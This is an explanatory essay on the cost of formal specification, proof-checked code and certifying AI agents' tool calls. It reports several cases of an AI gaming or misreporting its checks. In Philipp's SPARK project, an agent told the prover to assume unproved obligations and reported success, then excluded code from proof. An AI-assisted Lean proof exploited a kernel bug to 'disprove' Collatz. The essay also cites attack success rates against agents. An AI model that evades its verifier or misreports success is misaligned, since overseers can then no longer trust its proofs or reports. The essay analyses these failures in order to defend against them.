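A specification written from a description in ordinary language avoids copying the code's mistakes, but it can still be too strict and reject correct behaviour, or too loose and accept incorrect behaviour. Researchers score both errors but use conflicting terms. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) calls the ability to reject wrong behaviour "completeness", while *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls it "soundness".

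*Verus-SpecGym* asks models to write specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Many of its tests come from Codeforces, a contest site where participants try to find inputs that break one another's programs. The scores fell when researchers added tests for looseness:

| Model | Accepts the valid examples | Also rejects the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
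| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that looked right on valid examples were too loose. When the same model reviewed its own work, it caught most of the faults but approved 49 of the 191 specifications that tests had shown to be wrong.

Newer models would probably score higher, but contest problems are easier than most commercial work because their writers try to avoid ambiguity. In the SWE-Proof experiment, which used real bug reports and the newer Claude Opus 4.8, only 56 per cent of the model's specifications passed an audit.

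*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports much worse results for 25 freely available models, tested on 26 descriptions with four styles of prompt. With the best style, 8.6 per cent of the specifications passed the model checker. None passed with the other styles, partly because of set-up failures such as missing modules. Specula did far better, but it could read the code, used a stronger model and revised its work after errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from starting with a description.

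Some ways of scoring specifications also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a tool produces provable specifications for 10 programs out of 100, and those 10 catch 90 per cent of deliberately introduced faults. Its score is 90 per cent if only the successes are averaged, but 9 per cent if each failure counts as zero, as *KBSpec* (2026) proposes. A tool can also look worse than it is, because a proof may fail when the specification is right but the prover is too weak. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) addresses this by first testing verifiers on human-written specifications to find the most reliable one.

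### Ways to test a specification

The most direct way to test a specification is to run it on examples. Given inputs 3 and 5, a specification for max should accept 5 as the output and reject both 3 and 1,005. This takes almost no computer time, but a person has to know the right answers. Contest problems come with answers, while a company writing new software has to work them out.

That work can be useful in itself. Suppose the company's AI agent, which is limited to $500 a day, spends $400, receives a $100 refund and then tries to spend another $150. Whoever writes down the expected result has to decide whether refunds increase what the agent can still spend that day. Examples can also reveal a precondition that is too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores preconditions and postconditions separately so that a developer can see which one needs repair.

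Mutation testing needs fewer answers from people. A tool makes a small change, called a mutation, to a verified program and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too loose. Amaral (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied this to 794 Dafny programs, inspected some of the mutations that still passed by hand, and found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code. Weak specifications were evidently common even in published, verified programs.

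The inspection takes up the human time, because many surviving mutations are harmless. For example, a program for max gives the same result whether it tests x ≥ y or x > y, since the two tests differ only when the numbers are equal. *DafnyCert* (2026) saves people from examining such cases. It reports a specification as weak only if it finds both a changed program that still passes the proof and an input for which that program gives a different result. Even then, a person may have to decide whether the difference matters. A route planner, for example, can correctly return either of two equally short routes.

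Testing mutations can take a lot of computing, because one function may have hundreds of them and each needs its own proof attempt. *DafnyCert* therefore tries a smaller set that still catches most of the weaknesses. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts a specification as complete only if the verifier rejects every mutation. But no number of mutations would expose the swapped fuel reserves. If a tool changed the faulty program's 45 minutes to 44, the proof would fail, and the specification would look strong.

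Hickey instead relies on people reading the simplified, kernel-checked restatements that his AI agents supply with each specification. For max, one restatement might be that the result for 3 and 5 is 5, which is a theorem that follows from the full specification, though it looks like an ordinary test. A reader can also ask the agents to explain a definition, justify an assumption or prove a variant.

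A restatement can expose a hidden condition if the reader chooses it well. For the verified zlib library, a developer might propose that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The kernel would reject this restatement because the theorem covers only files under one gigabyte. If the AI agent instead chose a restatement limited to files under one megabyte, the kernel would accept it and the reader might never learn of the one-gigabyte limit.

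Hickey's compiler, his hardware tools and the software that runs on his processor total about 20,300 lines of Lean, and the restatements total 1,884. At the reading speed of 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, the restatements would take about nine hours to read and the other code about 100. Some of the 1,884 lines are probably proof that nobody needs to read, but reading formal statements carefully may be slower than 200 lines an hour. Hickey did not publish how much of his working time he spent reading the restatements.

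The three methods need different kinds of human work and would catch different mistakes:

| Method | Human work | Specification of max that is too loose | Swapped fuel reserves | One-gigabyte limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Working out the right answers | Caught by one wrong answer | Caught if the answers come from the aviation rule | Caught if someone tries a larger file |
| Mutation | Inspecting surviving changes | Caught | Missed | Usually missed |
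| Restatement | Choosing and reading statements | Caught if the reader asks whether the result is always one of the inputs | Caught if the reader knows the rule | Caught if the statement covers all files |

### Which costs have fallen

Of the three costs of specification, the cost of writing things down formally has fallen the most. Tan reports that expert mathematicians in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a result in advanced mathematics, needed a month just to state one key theorem in Lean. AI systems can now draft many formal statements in minutes. For invariants and internal contracts, the draft is nearly all a developer needs, because the verifier exposes most faults. But the benchmark results suggest that a large share of drafts of top-level specifications are still wrong, so the cost of finding and correcting the errors reduces the saving.

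Modelling a program's environment has become cheaper when that environment is software an AI system can read and run. Specula's models covered crashes and unusual message orders, and agents could compare them with the real code. Similar methods could help a developer model a library or database that a program depends on. But a proof requires the model to match the real software in every case, which matching recorded runs doesn't establish. The evidence also doesn't cover hardware, or an outside payment service whose code the developer can't see.

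There is much less evidence on whether AI lowers the cost of deciding what the software should do. Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026), in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment at IBM with a simulation of how knowledge spreads through an organisation. In each round of the simulation, a go-between could introduce people to one another, and groups of people who all knew each other could produce new ideas. The specification combined ordinary language with some mathematics, and the experiment did not use a proof assistant.

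Before writing any code, an AI system reviewed the specification and found several ambiguities, including whether the new connections lasted beyond the round. The AI recommended keeping them, but the human decided to remove them. The AI also noticed that a formula would divide by zero when nobody had any ideas yet, and the human accepted its suggested fix. The review and coding took 20 minutes, about a sixth of the time it took to correct the same simulation by running it and looking at the results. The program appeared to work on the first attempt.

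Part of that saving may have come from having already built the simulation once, and the case involved only one small program. The AI system also sometimes overlooked parts of the specification once the document grew beyond a few pages. Still, the experiment suggests that AI can reduce the work of deciding what to specify by finding the questions early, even when a person has to answer them. A company with one decision-maker might settle them in minutes, while one whose customers disagree could still spend weeks.

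## Whether a checked proof can replace human review

Kleppmann's prediction depends partly on proofs sparing programmers from reading AI-written code. A company's savings would depend on how much of that code its developers still read, and on what problems they would catch that a proof checker does not.

### What review costs now

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. (A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.) After ten months the developers had roughly reached the goal, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

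The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the company moved much of the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
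| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Of these, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People were doing more review than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

He and colleagues did not measure reviewers' hours, but their other figures allow a rough comparison of review and token costs. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on the coding agent Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, $19 pays for less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, so a careful review can easily cost more than the tokens that produced the change. Review also causes delay. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by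 the same author in the same month.

These figures support Kleppmann's view that review is becoming the scarce resource. But the company coped without any proofs, mostly by handing review over to AI tools. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes or follow changes with bug fixes more often. He et al. warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems, so the loss of human review may still cause problems later. If it doesn't, proofs would save less human review than the optimistic argument assumes.

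### Philipp's experiment

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an attempt to rely on proof instead. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write encryption routines, software for several internet security protocols and a chat client, all in Ada and its verifiable subset SPARK. A human supervisor gave strategic hints and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for the agents. People wrote 1,800 of the collection's 77,700 lines. SPARK's prover proved all 49,280 proof obligations, which are the conditions the tool derives from the code and its annotations.

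Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them was FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof:

```
240 hours ÷ 6 hours of supervision                       = 40 times less
240 hours ÷ 12 hours, with extra review and preparation  = 20 times less
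```

Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. A senior developer would presumably have made the saving look smaller.

The supervisor spent too few hours to have read everything, so the automatic checks did replace line-by-line reading. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, reading the SSH module alone (3,800 lines) would take 19 hours, more than the supervision of all three modules took.

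However, only a few encryption routines were proved to compute the right function. For the protocol software and the schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, the prover established only that the code has no run-time errors. A reviewer of this code could stop looking for those errors, but would still not know whether it followed the relevant standard.

### Defects that survived the proof

In two places the code did not follow the standard. SSH, the remote-login protocol, derives its encryption keys by feeding four values to a hash function in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

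```
standard:   key = hash(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:      key = hash(K, X, H, session_id)
```

Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, also appeared to work because it didn't depend on these keys. The mistake became apparent only when the two programs exchanged their first encrypted packet.

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the number of bits its encoding routine should pack into each value depends on the size. The agent's code always packed two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. The proofs succeeded, and so did the official tests for the smallest size, but the tests for the larger sizes failed. Philipp classes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The proofs about FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so one could equally say that nobody had specified the encoding.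 A proof against a complete formal version of each standard would have caught both mistakes, and Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish such versions.

The agents also tried to bypass the prover. When one of them could not prove some obligations, it inserted commands telling SPARK to assume them, and reported success. The supervisor noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid this. The agent then excluded many pieces of code from proof. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately lies outside SPARK, so Philipp could not ban exclusions outright, and somebody has to look at each one.

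The verified zlib library described earlier had two other kinds of fault, one in an unverified archive reader and one in Lean's runtime. kirancodes compares the first with the results of a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested the C compiler CompCert with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but found some in the unverified front end, which reads the source code.

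Sorted by cause, the defects look like this:

| Cause | Example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification omitted or misstated a requirement | Swapped SSH values, FrodoKEM encoding | Connecting to OpenSSH, official test values |
| The agent evaded the proof | Assumed obligations | Human review |
| The code lay outside the proof | zlib archive reader, CompCert front end | Randomised testing |
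| The trusted base had a fault | Lean's runtime | Randomised testing |

Tests exposed most of these defects, while human reading exposed only one kind. This offers some support for reducing review, but it doesn't show that reviewers would have missed the other defects. An engineer checking against the SSH standard might have noticed the swapped values immediately. The table also includes only defects that somebody found, and nobody has reported an independent audit of Philipp's collection that would show how many remain.

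### The Lean kernel error

The checker worked correctly in all of those cases, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a proof of something false. A checker is sound if it never does this. Two months earlier, Klaus and colleagues had written that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof.

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

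In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the commenter skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of the bug. For a certain kind of self-referring definition, Lean's kernel builds a simplified helper definition, and it never checked the parts of the original that the helper left out. A proof's author could hide a meaningless expression in those parts and use it to prove the statement False, which should have no proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so the author could then prove any theorem. The developers describe this as a mistake in the kernel's code, not in the logic that Lean implements. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the definition, so the author needed a small program that passed it straight to the kernel.

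On 28 July, three days after the bogus disproof became public, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers produced a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

Nanoda checked the parts that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. Without that fix, nanoda wrongly accepted the hidden expression. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its author had adapted the faulty part from Lean's kernel.

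*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was a cheat, and so could Claude. Kumar had used the disproof to publicise his company, which relies on a formally verified proof checker. The essay's author is betting that within a year an incorrect "proof" will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

### Proofs from a strong optimizer

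A person who makes a mistake in a proof is very unlikely to write the one strange definition that a kernel mishandles, but an AI system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to. Openwall (2026), a site that publishes security notices, quotes de Moura's prediction that this "is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs.

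Other discoveries that summer support him. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which was fixed six days before the Collatz one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported that a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts pieces out of text, made Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked. The researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

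A kernel bug matters most when the program is wrong. If the program meets its specification, an AI system can find a valid proof without using the bug. If it doesn't, no valid proof exists, and any proof the kernel accepts must exploit a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 programs violate their specifications, and that an AI system trying to prove them correct happens to exploit a kernel bug one time in a hundred. The kernel will then wrongly accept an average of 0.5 programs. If the system has learned to exploit the bug every time, the kernel will accept all 50. An AI system may well repair the program instead of exploiting the bug, but a checker that was reliable enough for human authors may still not be reliable enough for an AI system trained to get proofs accepted.

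### More checkers and more tests

One defence is to export the finished proof as plain data and check it separately, so that no program hidden among the proof files can interfere. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for this, which also confirms that the theorem proved is the one intended. It would have stopped Hulin's bug but not the Collatz one. In the release notes for the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) therefore advises anyone who might receive a proof written to deceive the checker to run an up-to-date copy of nanoda as well, and promises to invest in more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site run by Lean, already lists more than a dozen.

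The Riemann Hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers whose claimed proof ran to 17 million lines, shows what thorough checking looks like. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that no person could digest it. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library) announced that they had full confidence in it. Their statement, which appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives four reasons:

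1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same exported data.
3. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers in different programming languages had accepted the exported proof.

Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent.

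The extra checks with nanoda and con-leche took little computing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded about 28 minutes for nanoda and just over three for con-leche, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). On a server that cost $10 an hour, the nanoda run would cost less than $5. Some checks are much slower. Sutherland's run of the full exported proof through Lean's own kernel was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

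A second checker helps less if it tends to accept the same bogus proofs as the first. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bogus proof in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. Their mistakes are not independent if one checker contains code copied from the other, as lean4lean does, or if an AI system searches for a bogus proof that passes both. A developer can make such a search harder by withholding one checker from the AI system until the proof is finished.

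Users of auto-active verifiers have a harder time getting an independent check. Philipp had four SMT solvers, but they all work on formulas that the same tool derives from the code, so a mistake in that translation could invalidate all their results. A full check of his proofs also took hours.

More checkers would not have caught the swapped SSH values, because the proofs were valid. Philipp relied on 1,600 tests and on connecting his programs to other people's implementations to catch faults of that kind. This took little work because standards bodies publish test values for encryption, and because OpenSSH and similar programs already exist. A company writing new business software usually has neither. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Philipp did not have the generated tests audited separately. He suggests having several agents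 implement the same standard independently and comparing the results, an old technique that used to be too expensive. It would multiply the cost of writing the code, but that cost is now small. Agents based on the same model may still misread a standard in the same way.

### How much review remains

Once a proof has been checked, people no longer have to read it or search the verified code for errors the theorem rules out. For the Riemann Hypothesis, that left almost nothing to review, because experts had agreed on the statement before anyone had a proof. For software, people still have to compare the specification with the standard or the customer's wishes, examine every assumption and exclusion, and review the code outside the proof. They also have to judge qualities that no theorem describes, such as Philipp's examples of whether an interface feels smooth and whether the design is sound.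 His agents copied the FrodoKEM code for each size instead of sharing it. A proof would not reveal this duplication, which makes later changes more work.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code among coworkers, as He and colleagues note, and a proof does not do this. Philipp insists that engineers remain accountable for generated code and must be able to read and explain it. A company that agrees will keep paying people to read at least some of the verified code.

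In the earlier example where unverified code needed two person-years of review, the verified program is competitive only if the proof saves at least 78 per cent of that review. Philipp's hours suggest that this is achievable for encryption and similar code, which has published standards, official tests and independent implementations to compare with, though part of the saving comes from the tests. Code without these needs to keep more of the review. A competitor may also spend less than two person-years on review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, four out of five pull requests already went through without a written comment from a human reviewer.

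## The time and compute needed to certify each AI action

A developer pays for the proof of a program once, and again whenever the program changes. Per-action certification, which means checking each action of an AI system against a formal rule before the action takes place, costs something every time the system acts. An AI agent acts mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to refund an order or delete a file. Developers can certify tool calls in three ways:

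- A verified gate is a program that tests each call against the rules. People prove the gate correct once and then simply run it.
- A proof-carrying action arrives with its own proof, and the receiver only has to check it.
- Proof search means looking for a new proof each time the agent wants to act.

A gate can decide in microseconds, while a proof search can take minutes or fail altogether.

### Verified gates

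One of the busiest verified gates decides who may do what on Amazon Web Services. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how a team at Amazon spent four years replacing the old Java program with one written and proved in Dafny. Customers write policies that allow or deny certain requests, and the core of the specification is short:

```
if any policy denies the request:       deny
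otherwise, if any policy allows it:     allow
otherwise:                              deny
```

Amazon's services call this program more than a billion times a second. At that rate, a check that used one microsecond of processor time would keep 1,000 cores busy, and a check that used 5 milliseconds would need five million.

The verified program is faster than the old one, cutting the average delay by 65 per cent across all services. On four busy services that the team examined closely, the delay that only one request in a thousand exceeds fell by 85 per cent. At a billion requests a second, one in a thousand is a million every second. Amazon does not publish the absolute times, but its charts are in microseconds.

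The machine runs only the ordinary code, so a proof does not itself change a program's speed. A careful rewrite without proofs might also have been faster than the old Java version. But the proofs let the engineers try riskier optimisations, such as no longer copying data that never changes, and confirm that every decision stayed the same. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that verified code has often been faster than the code it replaced, but seL4 and the verified file systems described earlier were somewhat slower than their unverified rivals.

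Gates for AI agents can be just as quick. *NOMOS* (2026) describes one that turns a company's written policy into rules and averaged 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 recorded calls. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports less than a millisecond for a similar check. These gates are fast because they only compare a few facts, such as whether the customer owns the order.

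In the *NOMOS* experiments, a simulated conversation took 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it. The checks account for almost none of the difference. Some of it may come from refusals, because the agent has to try something else when the gate refuses a call. If that takes three seconds, one refusal adds as much time as a million checks.

A competitor who wants some protection without formal rules can ask a second language model to judge each action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that this raised model fees over 200 simulated airline conversations from $10.83 to $13.08 with GPT 5.4 and from $47.07 to $50.26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or between one and two cents per conversation. A gate costs even less to run. In the *NOMOS* comparison, a language-model judge made 347 model calls where the gate made none, and agents completed about as many tasks with either. Once somebody has written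 the rules, a verified gate therefore has no competitive disadvantage in running cost.

### What gates block by mistake

A gate can still lose its owner business by refusing legitimate actions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a gate written in Lean. The gate lets a call through only if a rule permits it, every requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and all the facts needed for the decision are available. The rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. The researchers proved that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. They checked this proof when they built the gate, so the gate needs no new proof for each call.

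In one test, five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, handled simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Without the gate, the models carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls in 1,390 conversations. With it, they carried out none. The models completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the gate and 70.9 per cent when it explained its refusals, a difference small enough to be chance. When it refused without explanation, they completed 68.9 per cent, a statistically significant drop. Models that got no explanation often repeated the same forbidden call.

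The loss was larger than average in the shop, where the share of tasks completed fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent even with explanations. Some of the blocked calls there broke only a rule that was stricter than the shop's own policy.

In a second set of tests, attackers tried to trick the agents, which this time had permission to read data but not to change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time, down from 57.9 per cent, but the agents completed only 12.5 per cent of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1 per cent. In about half of the lost tasks, the gate had blocked the registration of a medical patient. Most of the others needed a booking, a trade, an email or some other change that the agents had no permission to make. For the phone company, where legitimate tasks rarely changed anything, agents completed about 75 per cent of tasks with or without the gate.

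Most of this loss therefore came from the permissions the researchers chose, and a company could grant more. Refusals of calls whose effects the gate could not predict would be harder to fix. The gate refused 5,792 of these calls, and nearly half were general shell commands, which can do almost anything a user can do on a computer. To allow such commands safely, a developer may need a proof about what each one does.

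The gate also does not control what an agent writes to a customer. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, no tool call had changed anything. The harm was in the reply, such as a wrong bill or a manipulated diagnosis.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of attaching a proof to an action comes from work on operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let users install small programs in the core of an operating system without trusting their authors. Their main example was the packet filter, which looks at each message arriving from the network and decides whether an application should receive it. A filter runs fastest inside the core, but a faulty one could damage the whole system there. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

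1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read the message but write only to a small scratch area.
2. The filter's author writes the machine code and a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The operating system works out, from the code itself, the exact formula that must be true for the code to be safe.
4. It checks that the attached proof really proves that formula. If so, it runs the code without any further safety checks.

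On a workstation of the time, finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as the 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds needed to check one. The filters had at most 47 instructions and no loops. A routine with a loop took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but a person had to write the loop invariant. Necula and Lee warn that proofs can, in principle, grow exponentially with the length of the program.

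The usual alternative was an interpreter that checked every memory access while the filter ran. Proof-carrying code saved about 1.4 microseconds per message compared with the interpreter, so it made up for the time spent checking the proof after about 1,200 messages, or little more than a second of traffic on the researchers' network. Making up for the 5 to 10 seconds spent finding the proof would take another 3.5 to 7 million messages, or one to two hours of traffic. A filter used for a day saves far more time than it takes to find and check the proof.

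Many of an AI agent's actions happen only once, so each needs its own proof. An agent that writes a script to process 10,000 invoices can attach one proof to the script, but an agent that makes 200 different decisions needs 200 proofs and has to find each one before it can act. Having agents find the proofs suits a bank that receives requests from many of them, because the bank only has to check the proofs. But the agent's task takes just as long as if the bank had searched for the proofs itself.

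*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) objects that an AI system's proof may not match what the system does. This would be a serious weakness if the system wrote the formal description of its own action, but in the 1996 design the receiver derives the formula to be proved from the code it is about to run, so a proof about different code normally fails.

### Searching for a proof before each action

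The time a search takes depends mostly on what it has to prove. For simple rules, an SMT solver can be nearly as fast as a gate. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* reports an average of 0.44 milliseconds for the core of its formal calculation.

Turning rules and actions into formulas can take much longer than checking them. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a solver-based system that adds 4.38 seconds to each complete run of an agent. The translation, done in a single call to a language model, takes 92.5 per cent of that time, leaving about a third of a second for the solver and everything else. Ordinary commands in coding work take 4 to 6 seconds each, so this delay would be hard to notice in a run with many of them.

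A search can also be quick if it has only a few possibilities to try. When LeanGuard refuses a call because of a wrong value, a Lean program can look for a similar call that the rules allow. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the program can suggest 40 and prove that this is allowed, provided the task permits a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded refusals. The program found an acceptable call for 88 of them, with a median time of 2 milliseconds and a maximum of 70. It tried only a limited list of changes, so some of the other 164 may also have had a solution. The agents never received the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed with them.

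Harder questions need a more open-ended search. For example, before an agent installs a program it has just written, it may have to show that the program never sends customer data outside the company. A gate cannot settle this by looking up a few facts, but a language model might be able to prove it using a system such as *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which revises a Lean proof until it succeeds or reaches an outside limit. No published timings seem to exist for an agent that runs such a search before every action. In Fiducia's project, described earlier, one difficult case took four days and still had gaps.

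### Why the longest searches matter most

Suppose an attempt takes time t to write and time c to check, and succeeds with probability p. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

```
mean delay = (t + c) / p
```

If a proof takes 30 seconds to write and 5 milliseconds to check, and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the mean delay is 60 seconds. Raising the chance of success to 90 per cent cuts the delay to 33 seconds. Making the checker faster would save almost no time.

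Some proofs are much harder than others. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plans for an airline's customer-service agent and used Dafny to try to prove that the plans obeyed the airline's rules. Of 68 plans, 48.5 per cent passed at the first attempt, and three remained unproved after eight retries. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, fewer than one plan in 200 would have remained unproved after eight attempts. Three failures are a small sample, but they suggest that a plan that has failed several times is likely to fail again.

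A few hard cases can dominate a long task. Suppose 99 per cent of proofs take one second and the other 1 per cent take an hour. The mean is about 37 seconds, although no single proof takes anything like that long. In a task of 200 actions, the chance of meeting at least one hour-long proof is:

```
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent
```

If the developer stopped every search after a minute, the mean time would fall to 1.6 seconds, but the agent would fail to get a proof for two actions in an average task. It would then have to skip them, find another way or ask a person, even if both actions were safe. A solver may also run out of time because of an irrelevant difference in wording, the same brittleness that troubles developers.

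The facts may also change before a long search finishes. A proof that an account holds enough money is useless if a withdrawal during the search leaves too little. If relevant changes happen at random, once every 30 seconds on average, a 30-second search has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing before the next change. Repeating the search until it produced a usable proof would take 82 seconds on average. With a change every 10 seconds on average, it would take about 10 minutes. A gate largely avoids this problem because it can check the current facts immediately before the action. For the same reason, Sankar and colleagues would send a repaired call through the gate even though it comes with a proof.

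### A task of 200 actions

Consider an agent that carries out 200 actions one after another. Assume that each action takes 5 seconds, a check takes 5 milliseconds, and a proof search takes 30 seconds and always succeeds. Assume also that the model writes 20,000 output tokens for each proof, at $20 per million:

```
actions alone:    200 × 5 s                        = 1,000 s, about 17 minutes
checks:           200 × 0.005 s                    = 1 s
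proof searches:   200 × 30 s                       = 6,000 s, or 100 minutes
model fees:       200 × 20,000 × $20 per million   = $80
```

The checks add 0.1% to the length of the task, too little for customers to notice, but the proof searches make the task seven times as long. If half of the attempts fail, they add 200 minutes and $160.

Whether $80 is too much depends on the work. A bank moving its accounts to a new database might gladly pay it. A shop whose agent answers routine questions could not afford it, because certifying each action would cost 40 cents, or $400,000 for a million actions a day.

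### Proving a plan instead of each action

An agent can avoid most of these searches by proving a whole plan before it starts. In Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues built, a language model writes the plan as a kind of flowchart. Each step may call a tool, and the results determine which branch comes next. Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can never get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.

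For example, before it cancels a reservation, the airline's agent must confirm that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip. Dafny rejects a plan that looks up the reservation and cancels it if the passenger booked within the past 24 hours, because the plan skips the check on past flights. The model can then correct the plan before it runs.

A proof about a whole plan can also cover later actions. One rule in the experiments required an agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent requests the write, a gate cannot determine whether the read will follow. A proof about the plan can guarantee that it will, as long as the agent follows the plan. Soteria also checks each call as it happens, because the agent may depart from the plan and some plans remain unproved.

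He and colleagues report the model fees for each task. With Claude Opus 4.6, the results were as follows, counting a task as successful only if the agent broke no rules:

| Tasks | Fees per task, without and with Soteria | Successful, without and with | Fees per success, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32, $0.80 | 52%, 88% | $0.61, $0.90 |
| Shop | $0.37, $0.64 | 47%, 90% | $0.80, $0.71 |
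| Files and documents | $0.97, $0.43 | 12%, 19% | $8.38, $2.32 |

Soteria made each customer-service task more expensive because the model had to write a new plan after every customer message. For the shop, fees rose per task but fell per successful task. The tasks with files and documents needed only one plan, which saved the agent enough wasted steps to cut the total bill by more than half. Proof at run time can therefore pay for itself if the plan also helps the agent do its job.

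Soteria compares less favourably for a company that doesn't care about broken rules and counts every completed task. By that measure, the unprotected agent finished 30 per cent of the tasks with files and documents, and Soteria finished 19 per cent. Soteria remained well ahead on customer service by either measure. With the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria cost four times as much per airline task as the unprotected agent. The researchers also corrected some of the rules while examining the results, which a company could not do before serving its first customers.

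Reusing proofs also reduces the number of proof searches needed. Soteria's model could build its plans from smaller plans that Dafny had already proved, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds. With these smaller plans, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The more general a proof is, the more it can be reused. A proof that an agent may spend $40 after spending $60 of a $100 budget covers only that case. If the developer instead proves that the agent may make any payment no larger than the remaining budget, the proof covers every case. The developer then has a verified gate, which only has to compare each payment with the remaining budget before allowing it.

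An agent can also run several proof searches at once. This saves time but not fees, and it works only if the actions don't depend on one another. Suppose an agent with a daily spending limit of $500 wants to make two $300 payments. If it proves each payment safe assuming it has spent nothing yet, both proofs succeed, but together the payments exceed the limit.

For the task of 200 actions, these methods would change the sums as follows:

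| Method | Time added | Model fees |
|---|---|---|
| A separate search for each action | 100 minutes | $80 |
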